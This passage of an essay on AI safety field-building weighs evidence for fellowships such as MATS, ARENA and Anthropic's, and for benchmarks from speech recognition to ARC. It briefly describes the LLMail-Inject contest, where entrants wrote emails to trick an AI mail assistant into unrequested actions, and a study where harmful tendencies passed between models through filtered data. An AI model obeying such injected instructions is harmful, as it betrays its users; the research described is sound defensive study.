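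Some individual answers are more informative. One alumnus said that without MATS they probably would not have gone into technical research, which is the sort of change a field-builder hopes for, though they were less than 70% sure that it was a good one. Another said that the programme had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, and two of these had jobs in pretraining at Anthropic, according to the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. (Pretraining is the stage in which a developer trains a model on a vast amount of text.)

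### Is it really 80%?

In autumn 2025, MATS advertised that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded organisations in the area. In its next advertisement, MATS dropped the pre-2025 restriction and applied roughly the same figure to all its alumni.

MATS did not explain in either advertisement how it got the 80% figure. After the 2024 survey, it said it was looking up where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that search, it is better evidence than the survey, because it does not depend on who replied. But "safety or security" is broader than alignment, and people will disagree about which jobs count.

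Results from soon after the programme look weaker. MATS followed people from its spring 2024 extension, whom it had already selected twice. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had not found work. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. The percentages would fit a group of about 18 people, so one or two people's outcomes could change them a lot. Some may have needed more time, which would help to explain why the later figure is higher.

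MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025. The results appear in the same unsigned 2026 analysis as the selection scores. The analysis is evidently internal, because it uses MATS's private application records and mentors' ratings and makes recommendations for the next cohort. An AI coding assistant also appears to have done much of the work, since one note mentions saving a fault in the application form "to project memory". The data are valuable, but the written conclusions need checking against the tables.

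One of them fails the check. The analysis concludes that alumni mostly credited MATS with giving them connections and credentials, and that they named skills less often. The table lists skills first:

| What alumni said MATS gave them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

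The conclusion is defensible only if you add the mentions of the CV, the connections and the reference, for a total of 75. But one person could presumably choose all three, so these could come from as few as 30 people. The survey is better evidence that alumni valued both kinds of help than that either mattered more.

The figures for employers look less reliable. MATS reports that among 18 respondents from one recent group, 94% worked at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. Some employers could count as both, but it is hard to believe that all 18 respondents worked at leading companies, so the answers were probably miscoded. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond, which makes the survey an upper bound on what MATS achieves.

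### Signs of selection

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 203 of the 295 fellows (69%) from the winter of 2023–24 to the summer of 2025 had at least one publication, based on records that don't depend on alumni filling in a form. The records appear to list fellows who stayed for the extension separately. About 75% of them had published, compared with 59% of those who left after the main programme. The extension gave fellows more time to finish a paper, but MATS also chose who could stay. The gap could therefore come from the programme's help or from selection, as could the programme's results as a whole.

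In the same analysis, the best single predictor of publishing after MATS in two recent cohorts was an applicant's publication record before it. We would expect this if MATS partly selects people who would have published anyway. But the samples were small, and people with good records could also make better use of a mentor.

Mentors also favour people who are already committed to AI safety. MATS scored applicants on their "theory of change", their account of how their work would make AI safer. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth for this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation were also more likely to be ranked.

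Scholars' predictions of what they would have done without MATS give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 24% said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would probably have done it with one. If nobody chose both answers, 37% would have been doing such research anyway, 43 percentage points below the advertised 80%. That gap probably overstates the programme's effect, because the scholars were predicting only one winter. Some who expected to be in classes or at a technology company would have come to alignment a year or two later.

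MATS's ability to select is also limited. Its staff compared fellows' applications with mentors' later ratings of them, and found that the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A programming test that strongly predicted who got in did not predict mentors' ratings at all. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, so the applications may still have separated good candidates from poor ones. But among those admitted, the ranking seems to have been fairly arbitrary.

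### Comparing the narrowly accepted with the narrowly rejected

If the order of applicants near the cutoff is close to arbitrary, an evaluator can use it much like a lottery. Suppose that a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. Applicants on 71 and 69 are probably much alike, but only one of them gets a place. If 60% of the people just above the line are working in the field 18 months later, and 45% of those just below it are, then the programme raised the chance by about 15 points for people at that level:

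effect at the cutoff = outcome just above the line − outcome just below it

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They fit a trend on each side of the admission cutoff and measure the jump at the cutoff, so the tendency of better applicants to do better isn't counted as an effect of the programme.

Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants. All 17 could contact those applicants, because they score everyone who applies, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded by publishing an assessment it had already prepared for a funder, and said it aimed to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

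Three things would make the design harder to use at MATS than in the example. One is the number of people it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60%, by the usual formula, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. This comes to about 170 people on each side of the line. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so it would need about three cohorts of that size, and would have to set aside anyone it later admitted from the list. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

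The useful cutoff for measuring the effect of MATS is the one each mentor drew between the last person to get an offer and the first to miss out. A single score with a fairly sharp cutoff decided which 600 people could apply to mentors, but mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of the 600. An evaluator who compared people on either side of that cutoff would be comparing two groups of rejected applicants, and would wrongly conclude that MATS had no effect.

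Rejected applicants also keep trying. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 26%, had applied before. Others presumably go to a different fellowship. The comparison would therefore show how much better MATS is than whatever rejected applicants do next, which may include MATS a year later. A funder deciding whether to pay for more places would still want to know this.

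Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, defended its approach in the comments on the audit. He said that MATS mainly aims to speed strong people into AI safety careers, and deliberately picks the strongest. He argued that anyone with a better option would take it, because MATS pays less and has less prestige than a job at a leading safety organisation. This is a fair point about their options when they join, but it doesn't show where they would have been two years later without MATS, when some would have found such a job by another route.

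Kidd also thought choosing fellows by lottery would do more harm than good. Mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and the most useful results take 6 to 18 months to appear, a long wait for someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. Thomas-Walters replied that her design uses past applicants, so no mentor would have to take anyone they had not chosen. She seems to be right. The scores already exist, and an evaluator can find most outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, though past applicants may need to consent to the new use of their data.

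Someone who works with ML4Good raised a better objection. Its bootcamps take about 15 people, but the organisers run them mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cutoff doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to find their own way into the field, so a programme may make more difference to those who barely get in. Both could be right, since a small effect on an exceptional researcher might be worth more than a large effect on an average one.

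Kidd says Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and kept them private.

### Earlier and cheaper programmes

AI Safety Camp takes people at an earlier stage. It puts them in mentored project teams for a few weeks and costs $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants. Its organisers commissioned an outside assessment, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb's directors disclosed that they had attended the camp, and their colleague Sam Holton led the analysis.

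Holton traced 101 people from three online camps. Excluding camp projects, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. He removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people who had plausibly changed direction. From this he estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. His most optimistic and pessimistic cost estimates were $6,000 and $60,000.

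Checking whether alumni changed direction is a better test than asking where they work, because it excludes people who were obviously in the field already. But it still has no comparison group. People who join an AI safety camp are usually interested in the subject, and some of the eight might have published within a few years anyway.

Holton's own survey gives a lower figure. Four of 24 respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the other 225 attendees, the rate would be 1.6%, and each new researcher would have cost between $37,500 and $187,500. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but the estimate depends heavily on the attendees missing from the survey.

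Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. The camp was indeed short of money, and during one edition, which had 130 participants, its organisers were warning that the next might not happen.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning skills in London over five weeks. In the summer of 2026 it received 571 applications, and 26 people completed the course. Participants' ratings of their own ability rose during the course from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in interpretability, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in designing tests for AI models. They thought learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation more than the speed, and that they might not have learned the material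 otherwise.

Placement figures can overstate a programme's effect on careers. Six of ARENA's 26 participants finished the course with full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA reported that all six had their offers before it began. ARENA attributed only two of the other participants' ongoing hiring processes to the course. It also advertises mainly to people who already know something about AI safety, and eight of the 26 were already working or training in the field. Others came from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. They are closer to the bystanders that field-builders want to reach, so their careers over the next few years would be worth following separately.

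BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has raised $35 million and says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of these roles or explanation of how BlueDot counted them. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run its AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that organisers will never know which steps people took because of a course, since people sign up when they are already interested. That is too pessimistic, because an oversubscribed course could estimate its effect by allocating some places by lottery. This would be easier for BlueDot than for MATS, because BlueDot's students don't each need a mentor who has agreed to work with them.

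### Fellowships inside a laboratory

Anthropic launched its own fellowship in December 2024, with six-month places for 10 to 15 people, and hoped each would be first or joint first author of a paper by the end. More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

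The lower publication rate does not necessarily mean that standards have fallen as the fellowship has grown, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and fellows can produce a paper without publishing it. Some of the work has been useful to others. In one project, a model that favoured owls generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the fellows had carefully filtered the data.

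Anthropic's fellowship does not require a doctorate, earlier papers or machine learning experience, and the company says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. But the 35% hiring rate is hard to interpret as evidence of training, because the fellowship also works as a four-month job interview. Anthropic benefits from hiring good fellows whether it trained them or found them, while the field gains much less from finding them if they would have joined another safety team anyway. Anthropic is one of the 17 organisations in Thomas-Walters's audit, none of which has published a comparison with the applicants it rejected.

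The company can also offer a job at the end, which most courses can't. In this it resembles the laboratories at Caltech and the Pasteur Institute that employed many of the early phage researchers.

### The cost of adding one researcher

Programmes rarely publish comparable costs, so these are rough estimates. Open Philanthropy recommended £817,200 (about $1 million) for ARENA (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). ARENA counted its January 2026 course, with 29 participants, as part of its 2025 grant period. If the grant also paid for the previous two courses, which had 27 and 28 participants, it came to about $12,000 a person. If it covered only one of those two, it came to about $18,000. For Anthropic's programme, 17 weeks at $3,850 a week plus four months of computing at about $15,000 a month comes to roughly $125,000 a person.

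| Programme | Length | Rough cost per participant | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | A few weeks | $600–3,000 | 5–10% become researchers who would not otherwise have joined |
| ARENA | Five weeks | $12,000–18,000 | 6 of 26 had safety jobs, all arranged beforehand |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, often with an extension | Over $27,000 | About 80% work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | About $125,000 | Over 65% published and over 35% joined Anthropic |

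The MATS figure covers only the stipend and computing for summer 2026, not housing, staff or the extension. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* earlier estimated the full cost of adding one person to a cohort at $20,000 to $25,000, which now looks too low.

The cost per additional researcher is higher than the cost per fellow. For MATS, dividing the cost per fellow by the generous gap of 43 points gives about $63,000 per additional researcher. If the true gap were 20 points, the figure would be $135,000. AI Safety Camp's middle estimates of $12,000 to $30,000 are much lower, but the programmes do different jobs. The camp may persuade someone to make a first attempt, and MATS may turn that person into a researcher whom an organisation wants to hire. Fellows also produce research while they train, so not all of the money goes on recruitment.

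Programmes need mentors' time as well as money. Nearly all the mentors whom MATS surveyed in the winter of 2023–24 said that taking another scholar would slow down their own projects. Even so, for the following winter, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 scholars, when it expected to have about 80 places.

Estimates for separate programmes cannot simply be added up, because many people attend several. One commenter on Arb's assessment started with AI Safety Camp, took an online course at the same time and then went through MATS and its extension. Organisations can also be counted more than once. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, which he co-founded, would not exist without the programme, and AI Safety Camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders as alumni.

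## Do shared benchmarks draw people into a problem?

Alignment programmes turn away most applicants, partly because every fellow needs some of a mentor's time. A shared benchmark can be open to everyone because software does most of the judging. If a benchmark alone could bring people into a neglected problem, it would be a much cheaper way to do so than a fellowship.

### Speech recognition and the common task

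The method comes largely from American research on speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for "extracting gold from the sea". His criticism largely ended interest in funding such work until the mid-1980s, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research. DARPA, the military agency that later ran the driverless car races, then wanted to fund the research again, but it needed a way to tell whether its money was producing progress. Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed a competition in 1985, and his colleague Charles Wayne ran the first one in 1987.

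The rules became known as the common task framework. They had four main parts:

- The organisers gave every team the same task and the same data to train on.
- Everyone agreed on the score in advance, and public software calculated it.
- The organisers kept the final test data hidden until the evaluation.
- A neutral judge ran the evaluation. For DARPA this was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body.

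Teams also had to explain their methods to one another when the results came out, according to a talk by the linguist Liberman, *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018).

The hidden data matter because a program could do perfectly on recordings it has already heard simply by memorising them. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write a benchmark score as an average:

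R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n test examples, such as a recording, yᵢ is the right answer, and f(xᵢ) is the program's answer. The penalty for any difference between the two answers is ℓ. If the organisers draw enough examples at random, the average penalty is a good estimate of how the program will do on new examples from the same source. If the program has trained on the test examples, the estimate can make it look far better than it is.

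Only two programs entered in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed explicit rules, while the one from the company BBN was a statistical model that learned from data, an approach some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won easily the following year, when DARPA invited five more teams.

### What a score does for a newcomer

BBN's win shows one way a benchmark can help outsiders. Experts had a low opinion of the method but could not dispute the number of words it got right. An unknown team with a good score likewise doesn't need a famous supervisor to vouch for it.

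Newcomers can also use a benchmark to see whether they are making progress. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to DARPA testing them twice a year began testing themselves every hour. Such testing replaces some of the feedback that a beginner would otherwise need from a specialist, which is the fourth of the six steps from bystander to contributor. The replacement is crude because a score shows that an idea failed but not why.

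A good score is also publishable. Koch and Peterson write that beating the best existing result became almost a requirement for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences. That is hard on people with other kinds of results, but it means students know exactly what to aim for.

There is less evidence about how many people these advantages brought in. Liberman says that taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without funding, but he gives no count, and he has some stake in the claim because he directs an organisation that supplies shared data. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against using them, and concluded that in research the mere existence of a benchmark can make a subfield grow. The interviews show what practitioners believe, but practitioners can easily mistake a benchmark that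 arrived during a boom for the cause of it.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has kept better records. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and entrants predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. The answers come from laboratories that have determined a protein's shape by experiment, or are about to, but have not yet made it public.

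The main score is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, and the other three percentages use limits of two, four and eight ångströms. A prediction with percentages of 20, 40, 70 and 90 scores 55. Independent assessors also examine the predictions, and don't learn who made them until after presenting their conclusions.

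The organisers started in 1994 by inviting known researchers and advertising in journals, according to *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence*, a review of the subject. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), who ran the contest, list the number of groups taking part in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*:

| Year | Groups | Change |
|---|---|---|
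| 1994 | 35 | |
| 1996 | 70 | +100% |
| 1998 | 98 | +40% |
| 2000 | 163 | +66% |
| 2002 | 215 | +32% |
| 2004 | 228 | +6% |
| 2006 | 253 | +11% |

Participation rose sevenfold in 12 years without a large cash prize, but the later growth came from software. *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*, a paper on the contest's data centre, reports that the number of human teams fell from 165 in 2004 to 160 in 2006, while the number of automatic servers (programs that return predictions without human help) rose from 63 to 93. A laboratory could run a server and also enter a human team, so more entries did not necessarily mean more people. The total also doesn't show how many groups returned from one contest to the next.

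CASP had trouble attracting physicists, even though they had long studied how proteins fold. The organisers wanted them because they thought predictions could not improve much further without more physics, and gave them an afternoon session at the 2006 meeting. Moult and colleagues reported that a major cultural difference remained, especially over the value of rigorous, large-scale testing, so the physicists apparently did not care much about the score.

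The most successful newcomer was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which entered in 2018 and again in 2020, when its program AlphaFold predicted many structures almost as accurately as experiments do. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Neither learned of the problem from CASP. Jumper had simulated proteins for his doctorate, and Hassabis had heard about protein folding from a fellow student in the 1990s. But CASP probably affected DeepMind's choice of problem. Koch and Peterson quote the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who thought protein structure suited DeepMind perfectly because it came with "clear objectives and metrics", which he said science almost never has.

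DeepMind did not enter the next CASP in 2022, though it continued to work on proteins. Some other groups may have lost their reason to compete. For CAPRI, a sister contest on predicting how proteins fit together, *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre- and Post-AlphaFold Era* counts 45 human groups in the rounds before AlphaFold became available and 32 in the rounds after, while the number of servers stayed at nine. The rounds had different targets, so AlphaFold may not explain the whole fall. CASP responded by dropping three categories for 2022 and adding four, including the shapes of RNA molecules, according to *New prediction categories in CASP15*.

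### ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, became the basis of an annual contest in 2010. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million images, then used them to sort new images into 1,000 categories. The organisers had only one correct label for each image, so a photograph of a strawberry and an apple might count only as "strawberry". They therefore allowed five guesses for each image and counted an error only if all five were wrong.

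Few teams entered the contest at first. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, counts 21 teams in the first three years combined. In 2011 the organisers added a second task, marking where in the picture the object was, and received "two brave entries".

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet challenge and beat the other teams by about ten percentage points. The number of teams rose to 24 in 2013, more than in the first three years together, and to 36 in 2014, with 123 entries. The data and the scoring had existed since 2010, so the benchmark alone had not been enough. Participation rose this much only after the 2012 result showed that a new approach worked.

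*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the winning error rates:

| Year | Winner | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A team using older methods | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

The newcomers of 2012 already had experience in AI. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, and Krizhevsky had trained them on small images. They were outsiders mainly because most specialists in image recognition had a low opinion of their method. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says there was a lot of stigma around deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He thinks researchers might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks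 such as ImageNet.

The contest is good evidence that a benchmark can revive a neglected method, which neural networks arguably were in 2012, although image recognition was not a neglected problem. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers' careers, treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning. That year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference on deep learning, which gave people who took it up a place to meet, as Cold Spring Harbor had done for the phage researchers.

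Some of the people the contest attracted later stopped working on images. Sutskever turned to language and co-founded OpenAI, and Krizhevsky left Google in 2017 after losing interest in the work. The contest's classification task ended the same year because there was little left to improve.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize combines a benchmark with prize money. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the first version of its puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much. The designers also checked that ordinary people could solve the puzzles, and at least two members of the public solved each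 one in the 2025 version.

That makes the problem unusually easy to understand, and many people tried it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries from March to November 2025, about ten each. The totals were about the same in 2024. The organisers ran the contest on Kaggle, a website where people regularly compete to analyse data, so many entrants probably came for the competition and knew nothing about the puzzles beforehand.

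A flat total could mean that most teams came back or that new ones replaced them all. One team that did return, the ARChitects, won in 2024 and came second in 2025, behind an Nvidia team that had built on the ARChitects' method. The Nvidia team could do this because the organisers require winners to publish their code. If contributors are people whose work others in the field use, the ARChitects clearly qualify.

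The rise in papers from 47 to 90 is a better sign of contribution than the number of entries, because a paper has to explain an idea, while a team can submit a small variation on somebody else's program ten times. The organisers gave $87,500 for papers and $50,000 for scores, according to the list of winners published by ARC Prize (2025). The contest isn't the only possible reason for the increase. During 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all began reporting their models' scores on the puzzles, which must have made the subject more attractive to researchers.

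Scores are also less exact than they look. The final test had only 120 hidden puzzles. If each counts equally and a program's chance of solving one is p, the typical error in its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ 120)

which is about four percentage points for the winner's 24%. Fourth and fifth place, on 6.67% and 6.53%, were less than one puzzle apart. Luckily the two received the same prize.

For 2026, ARC Prize planned to run the same contest again and add a third version of the benchmark, made up of hundreds of new games. Players would have to explore each game to discover its goal, and the score would compare how many actions AI systems and people need. Changing the format may attract new people, because last year's teams lose some of their lead. But existing participants also have to discard some of what they have learned, which could drive away those who were only just keeping up.

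### Interpretability and safety

Interpretability researchers now have a benchmark of their own. Aaron Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025, covering four tasks and five language models. One half tests methods for finding a circuit, the set of connections within a model that does a particular job, such as working out who received the drink in the sentence about Mary and John. The benchmark scores a circuit by removing everything else and checking how much of the model's ability remains:

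faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. It is m(N) for the whole network, m(C) when only the circuit is working normally, and m(∅) when no part of the network is. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the circuit keeps three-quarters of the preference for the right answer. A good method finds a small circuit that keeps nearly all of it. The other half of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information.

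Later that year BlackboxNLP, a workshop on understanding language models, used the benchmark for a shared task with a public leaderboard. Three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the half on circuits, and one team submitted two methods to the other half. Both halves produced better scores than before, so the task was useful to specialists, but it was very small compared with the ARC Prize.

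Money and Kaggle's existing pool of competitors explain some of the difference. Another reason is that a beginner can understand a grid puzzle in a minute but needs weeks of study before trying to find a circuit. A benchmark makes results easier to judge but not easier to produce. The count also leaves out researchers who use the benchmark in their papers without entering a contest.

Security contests show that safety research can attract larger numbers when the task is easy to attempt. In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft and academic partners ran from late 2024 to early 2025, entrants wrote emails meant to trick an AI mail assistant into doing something its user had not asked for. The contest drew 839 participants, who sent in 208,095 different attacks, an average of nearly 250 each. Anyone can write a deceptive email, and entrants quickly found out whether theirs had worked. Their attacks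 became a public dataset for people who design defences. But designing defences takes more training, and the number of attackers does not measure how many went on to try it.

Entrants in both contests had a score to aim at, unlike those in the AI Alignment Prize, who had to guess what the judges wanted. Clear scoring alone does not seem to be enough to attract people, because the interpretability task had clear scoring and still drew only a few teams.

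### Does the score replace the problem?

People who compete for a benchmark score may not care about the problem behind it. An early example is a collection of datasets that David Aha put online as a graduate student in the 1980s. According to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, the researcher Kiri Wagstaff complained that large numbers of people had competed to classify its irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. By her account, these people had entered machine learning without ever studying plants or fungi.

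Raji and colleagues object to treating a collection of convenient tasks as a measure of something as broad as "language understanding", but not to using benchmarks for a narrow practical task, such as transcribing speech. Many alignment problems are similarly broad, so benchmarks for them are likely to be stand-ins.

Koch and Peterson worry instead that benchmarks narrow a field's methods. If researchers can publish only by beating the best score, their safest choice is to make a small change to the method that holds it, which after 2012 was deep learning. Koch and Peterson estimated how much researchers published on different machine learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks surged in 2013, while work on rival methods stayed flat even though the field was growing quickly. They call the result a monoculture. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related paper,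 adds that the opacity of deep learning made research harder to judge without benchmarks, which strengthened their role further.

Older methods such as decision trees were easier to explain, and Koch and Peterson argue that researchers gave up explanation for accuracy. If they are right, benchmarks helped bring thousands of people into AI and also helped create one of its neglected problems, interpretability.

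A monoculture can also shut people out. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position*, a conference paper, that contests for the best score favour large laboratories, because they can afford more computing than a small group with a good idea. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that the people who choose the tests often also build and profit from the systems. If these criticisms are right, a benchmark's low barrier to entry may not last. In 2012, anyone with one good computer could compete on image recognition, but companies such as Google soon produced the leading entries.

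For AI safety, the most awkward evidence is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They collected dozens of models' results on standard tests of general ability and combined them into a single capability score for each model. They then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each of many safety benchmarks, using the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

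where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only because two neighbours have swapped places, ρ is 0.9. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, though scores on tests of social bias mostly did not. The closely correlated benchmarks included widely used tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement, one of which Hendrycks had helped to create. Someone who improves a score on one of these may have made the model better at everything, and a field-builder who counts that person as a safety researcher will overestimate the field's growth. Such tests can still be useful, because more capable models may really be more truthful. But a safety problem that shrinks whenever models improve probably doesn't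 need many extra people.

### Replies to the objection

Koch and Peterson's own history is a partial defence of benchmarks. Several families of methods competed on benchmarks throughout the 1990s and 2000s, and none took over. The monoculture came when one method began to improve reliably with more data and computing, and a few companies could pay for both. Benchmarks encouraged everyone to follow, but they had earlier helped two unfashionable methods, statistical speech recognition in 1987 and neural networks in 2012. Koch and Peterson also accept that progress was extremely fast, and say nobody can settle whether a monoculture is better or worse than ordinary science.

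*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on more practical grounds. Statisticians would have locked the test data away, but machine learning researchers put it online for everyone to use repeatedly, and benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Its main example of success is ImageNet. This is a reasonable verdict on deep learning, but a benchmark for honesty or oversight might not work as well, because it is much harder to say what the right answers are.

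Organisers can also counteract the narrowing. The ARC Prize gave its largest award, $50,000, to a single-author paper by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau about a network with only seven million adjustable numbers, compared with AlexNet's 60 million in 2012. The third-placed paper described a system that learned each puzzle from scratch in about 20 minutes on one ordinary graphics card. Neither would have won on score alone. The organisers also limit how much computing a contest entry may use. Commercial systems, which did not compete for the same prizes, scored higher than the winning contest entry, with one reaching 54%, but at about $30 a puzzle instead of 20 cents.

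This does not protect the score itself. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code correctly without being given it, so the model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think AI developers may now be fitting their models to this kind of puzzle, intentionally or not, even though the final test puzzles remain secret.

People who care only about the score can still help with a problem if the score tracks it closely enough. Victorian manufacturers entered reapers in contests to win medals, and farmers still got the reapers. CASP comes close to this, because its entrants predict unpublished protein structures that biologists want. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers can draw wider conclusions from a score only if they state the assumptions linking the score to those conclusions and look for evidence on each assumption.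 A designer of a safety benchmark could start by testing whether a larger model scores better without any safety work.

Even CASP's score left out the question of how a protein folds, which interested many of the physicists the organisers had tried to attract in 2006. That question is still open. Koch and Peterson point out that AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it.

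## How much of a field's growth comes from recruitment, and how much from outside events?

ImageNet's contest took off only after a neural network won it, which its organisers had not planned. Whole fields also grow because of events nobody planned, so a funder who sees a field expand after years of grants can't assume that the grants caused the growth.

In his case studies for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort. American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is near the high end. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million to build it up, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that it would have grown much more slowly without that money. Environmentalism is near the low end. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who wanted their government to give more attention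 to air and water pollution rose from 17% to 53%. Major philanthropists supported hardly any of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day.

### Bioethics, cryonics and nanotechnology

Bioethics falls somewhere in between. Until the 1960s, American doctors mostly settled questions of medical ethics themselves. Then heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that medical skill alone could not answer, and scandals made them urgent. In the Tuskegee study, for example, government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

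The medical profession largely regarded this as a distraction. Theologians and philosophers took it up instead, and foundations paid for places where they could work on it full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

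Bioethicists were ready when government commissions and courts began looking for experts. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. Only 4.3% of larger hospitals surveyed in 1983 had one. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up, and two years later 60% had one.

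Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but says it is hard to know for sure.

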